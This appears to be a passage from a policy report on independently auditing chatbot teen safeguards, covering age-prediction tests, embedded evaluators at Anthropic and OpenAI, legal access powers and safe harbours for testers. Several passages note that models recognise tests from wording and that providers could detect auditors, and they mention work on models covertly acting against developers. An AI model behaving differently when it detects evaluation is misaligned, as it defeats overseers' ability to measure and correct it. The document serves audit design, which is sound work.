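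ChatGPT users can already see their age category. The display could also show the date of the last prediction and whether a decision is still pending. Suppose auditors register 40 accounts as adults, use them as a teenager would, and find that all 40 show "18 or older" after a week. If 38 of those decisions are final, the system has missed 38 simulated teenagers, but if they are still pending, the test ended too early. The provider should show prediction scores only to auditors, because a teenager who could see a score might learn which habits lower it.

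In a sandbox, the auditor could vary stated age, account age, times of use and topics separately. Two settings for each give 16 combinations, so testing them all on 50 histories takes 800 runs. On live accounts, a test that includes year-old accounts could take a year because the auditor may have to wait for the accounts to age. To check that the sandbox matches the product, the auditor can send the same 100 requests to both.

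In a replay, OpenAI would run its age model on the stored chat histories of people who had agreed to take part. This would preserve the original timing and replies, which a tester can't do by resending someone's messages from a new account. OpenAI already has the chats, so the sensitive information it would gain is the user's true age. If it learned that a supposed 19-year-old was 14, it could hardly keep her in the adult category.

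The auditor can avoid this by keeping the ages secret. It would send OpenAI a list of 5,000 volunteers' accounts, including 250 that belong to teenagers who registered as adults. OpenAI would return the model's prediction for each account after 14, 30 and 90 days of use, and only the auditor could work out how many of the 250 the model had identified. The auditor would then know about teenagers using the adult version, and should agree with their families in advance on what to do about it.

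### Queries on real conversations

In a pilot in the spring of 2026, three outside research groups studied how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules, but it couldn't block a finding for being inconvenient.

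The pilot was slow, and the researchers couldn't easily check the results because nobody could read the conversations. If a badly worded question sorted conversations into misleading categories, the error could go unnoticed. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones. In an audit of teen safeguards, that share could include the most important findings, such as how teenagers get around a restriction.

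Similar queries on ChatGPT's logs could settle the dispute over crisis hotlines. For each topic, OpenAI would count the teen-mode conversations that warranted a hotline and calculate the share that got one. But OpenAI can't use the logs to count the teenagers that age prediction misses, because a 13-year-old who registered as an adult appears in them as an adult.

Even so, outside researchers would choose the questions. The public now mostly gets the data that companies choose to release, and "there is no independent source to corroborate it", as the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Queries would only partly solve this problem, since the company would still run them on its own records.

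Some questions require access to the company's staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is mainly worried about AI systems escaping control, but the argument also applies to parental alerts, because a human reviewer decides whether a teenager's conversation is serious enough to send one. An auditor inside OpenAI could count how many conversations reach reviewers and how many the reviewers dismiss, and measure how long reviews take.

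### What Anthropic and OpenAI allowed in 2026

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

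These redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

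An audit of teen safeguards would have a similar problem, because accounts and chats are customer data. A total such as "the system found 180 of 250 teenagers" identifies nobody, so the auditor's contract should guarantee the right to publish it. Auditors also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

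OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for them, and two of the assessors give further terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
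|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits |
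| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, without payment |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

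OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they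 can ask to speak to more employees.

None of the four announced subjects includes age prediction, teen mode or the looser rules for verified professionals. OpenAI describes the focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", whereas teenagers use the released product. Transluce also studies child safety, but the broader assessment it plans for early 2027 will again cover OpenAI's alignment evaluations. METR might have enough access at Anthropic to examine the checks on security professionals, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't list those checks as a subject.

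An auditor of teen mode would need different records, such as the age model's predictions over time, the reviewers' decisions on alerts, and the dates each account received each feature. None of these requires access to an unreleased model.

### Verified professionals

A tester can pose as a 13-year-old, but not legitimately as a security researcher when the provider checks identities. Passing the check under a false name could involve forged documents and would give the tester abilities that the provider restricts because they are dangerous.

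OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with identity checks for individuals and a separate route for companies. The program still prohibits approved users from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission. Anthropic followed in April with its Cyber Verification Program, for work such as finding vulnerabilities and *penetration testing* (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

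Rules like these imply a pattern that an auditor can test:

| Request | Ordinary user | Verified professional |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a common type of software flaw | Answer | Answer |
| Help with a sensitive but authorised security test | May refuse | Answer |
| Help break into a stranger's system | Refuse | Refuse |

The auditor needs all three kinds of request because a product that answered everything for verified users would pass the tests in the first two rows, and one that ignored verification could pass those in the first and third.

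Security researchers can run this test without misrepresenting themselves. Each would send the same requests before applying and again after approval, so differences between people wouldn't affect the comparison. Researchers who don't apply should send the requests on the same dates, in case the company updates the model in between. No outside group seems to have published such a comparison for either company. Any group that does should report success rates by type of request and withhold dangerous answers.

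Genuine applicants can also show how often the check wrongly rejects people. If 40 qualified researchers apply and the company rejects six, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. The researchers need to agree in advance on who counts as qualified, or the company can say it was right to reject those six.

Auditors can measure how often the check lets impostors in only by sending impostors through it, which the company would have to authorise. The company could give those who pass an account that looks verified but has no access to the restricted abilities. The employees who run the check shouldn't know that a test is under way.

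### Legal powers

Several laws can help people outside a company check or challenge its claims, but only Article 40(4) of the EU Digital Services Act gives independent researchers access to non-public data:

| Law | Who can use it | What it provides | Which chatbots it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through a national regulator | Non-public data on systemic risks | Services designated as very large platforms or search engines |
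| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent auditors whom the company pays | A yearly audit, with access to data and premises | The same |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023, sections 100 and 104 and Schedule 12 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Information, remote viewing of tests, expert reports and audits | As passed, mainly those that search the web or let users share content |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, sections 5 and 6(b) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Action against deceptive claims, and compulsory reports | Most commercial chatbots |
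| California's SB 243 | People whom a violation has injured | Lawsuits for damages | "Companion chatbots" |

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving auditors of age prediction the access they need. Researchers can use it to study risks to minors and to users' mental health, and to assess how well a company reduces them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. Article 40(12) also gives researchers access to publicly available data, which doesn't include private chats.

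These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, and a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Even if the Commission classifies ChatGPT as a search engine, it is unclear whether a researcher could demand data about conversations that involve no search.

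Article 37 auditors must meet stricter independence conditions than OpenAI's embedded assessors have announced. A firm can't audit a company if it has sold that company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the audit checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which may not include every promise on a help page.

Ofcom can order a company to produce information it doesn't yet have, and can watch a specified test in real time. It could therefore ask for the replay on 5,000 accounts if the Online Safety Act covered the service. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share what they create with others. This leaves out some chatbots that only talk to one user. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

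In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice, and it doesn't have to prove intent. If the claim is aimed at parents, the FTC considers how a reasonable parent would understand it. A qualification on a separate help page may not correct a misleading announcement, so the FTC could judge Study Hours more harshly than an evaluator who compares the product with the help page.

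Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. The FTC could ask what tests OpenAI had run before telling parents that their teenager "cannot use ChatGPT" during Quiet Hours. In September 2025, the FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order OpenAI and six other companies to report on how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

SB 243, in force since January 2026, contains its own user-conditional rule. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The Institute saw no break reminders in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. Whether the lack of reminders breaks the law depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and separate chats count as one continuing interaction.

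The word "knows" also gives companies a reason to detect fewer teenagers, because these duties may not apply to a teenager whom the age model has missed. Another California law, AB 1043, weakens this incentive. As enacted, it requires operating systems to send apps a user's age range from January 2027, and it treats app developers who receive that range as knowing it. Testers will then have to set up the phone as well as the ChatGPT account, or the two may give different ages.

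### False accounts and a safe harbour

OpenAI's terms require users to register with accurate information, so a tester who invents a birth date may break them. Testers also sometimes need to collect ChatGPT's output automatically or try to get around its safeguards, and the terms restrict both.

In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious accounts to test job websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the accounts. Losing a three-month-old account can ruin a test of age prediction.

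*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. Companies would promise not to sue them, which the paper calls a legal safe harbour, and would protect their accounts from suspension through a technical safe harbour. For tests of teen safeguards, companies should explicitly allow false ages and long-running test accounts.

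If researchers have to register their accounts with the company first, they can't run the test without its knowledge. A university or another trusted third party could instead hold a sealed list of the accounts and give it to the company only after the test, or earlier if the company is about to close one of them.

The ethical case for testers posing as children is fairly strong, because the alternative may be to expose a real child to risky replies. The deception falls mainly on a company that has made public promises about how it treats children, but it can also affect people who never agreed to the test. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might contact the authorities if a teenager was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. When a tester acts out a suicide crisis, the team should therefore control a parent's account and have someone ready to answer immediately.

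A safe harbour can't protect testers from criminal law, and in some countries sexual material about an invented child can be illegal. Testers should get legal advice before they test sexual roleplay, and stop as soon as a chatbot starts to comply, since that is enough to show the failure.

### When a provider treats auditors differently

Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test. An AI company could similarly give known auditors' accounts stricter safeguards. The company could also treat auditors differently by accident, for example if its fraud software flags a batch of new accounts from one office, or if employees give a supplied test account every new feature before ordinary users get it.

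Suppose the provider's systems recognise a share q of the test accounts. Let g be the protection rate on recognised accounts and t the true rate for ordinary users. The auditor will measure:

measured protection = q × g + (1 − q) × t

If g is 0.95 and t is 0.70, an auditor whose accounts are recognised 80% of the time will measure 0.90. With unannounced accounts that are recognised 10% of the time, the auditor will measure about 0.73. This gap reveals the special treatment. With about 75 independent accounts in each group, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

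If the systems recognise both groups equally often, there will be no gap and both results will be too high. If they recognise every test account, the auditor's record could be identical for a safe and an unsafe product, no matter how many queries those accounts send. Behera and Payal's lower limit on errors then applies. Godinot and colleagues' result on flexible models is similarly discouraging.

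The auditor needs evidence from accounts that the provider can't identify as tests. Unannounced accounts help if testers use different devices, connections, payment cards and schedules. A stronger check is to compare the test accounts' age categories and settings with those that real users report.

A model can also recognise a test from the wording alone, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all conventional tests. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests. OpenAI's method, for example, changes only the name on each request.

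*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This protects users, but the company might fix only the examples it has seen. An auditor can check for this by withholding a random half of the prompts. Suppose both halves have a protection rate of 60%, and the auditor shows one half to the company. If that half later reaches 98% and the other only 65%, the fix did little for prompts the company had not seen.

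Auditors embedded in a company still need independent checks, because they usually have to trust that the company's records are complete. They can compare the records with chat histories that users have donated, as long as the company doesn't know who the donors are. To hide the donors, auditors should request a much larger set of records and check only the donors' records. If the company had altered or left out 5% of the relevant records, the chance that 59 randomly chosen donors' records would all match is about 5%.
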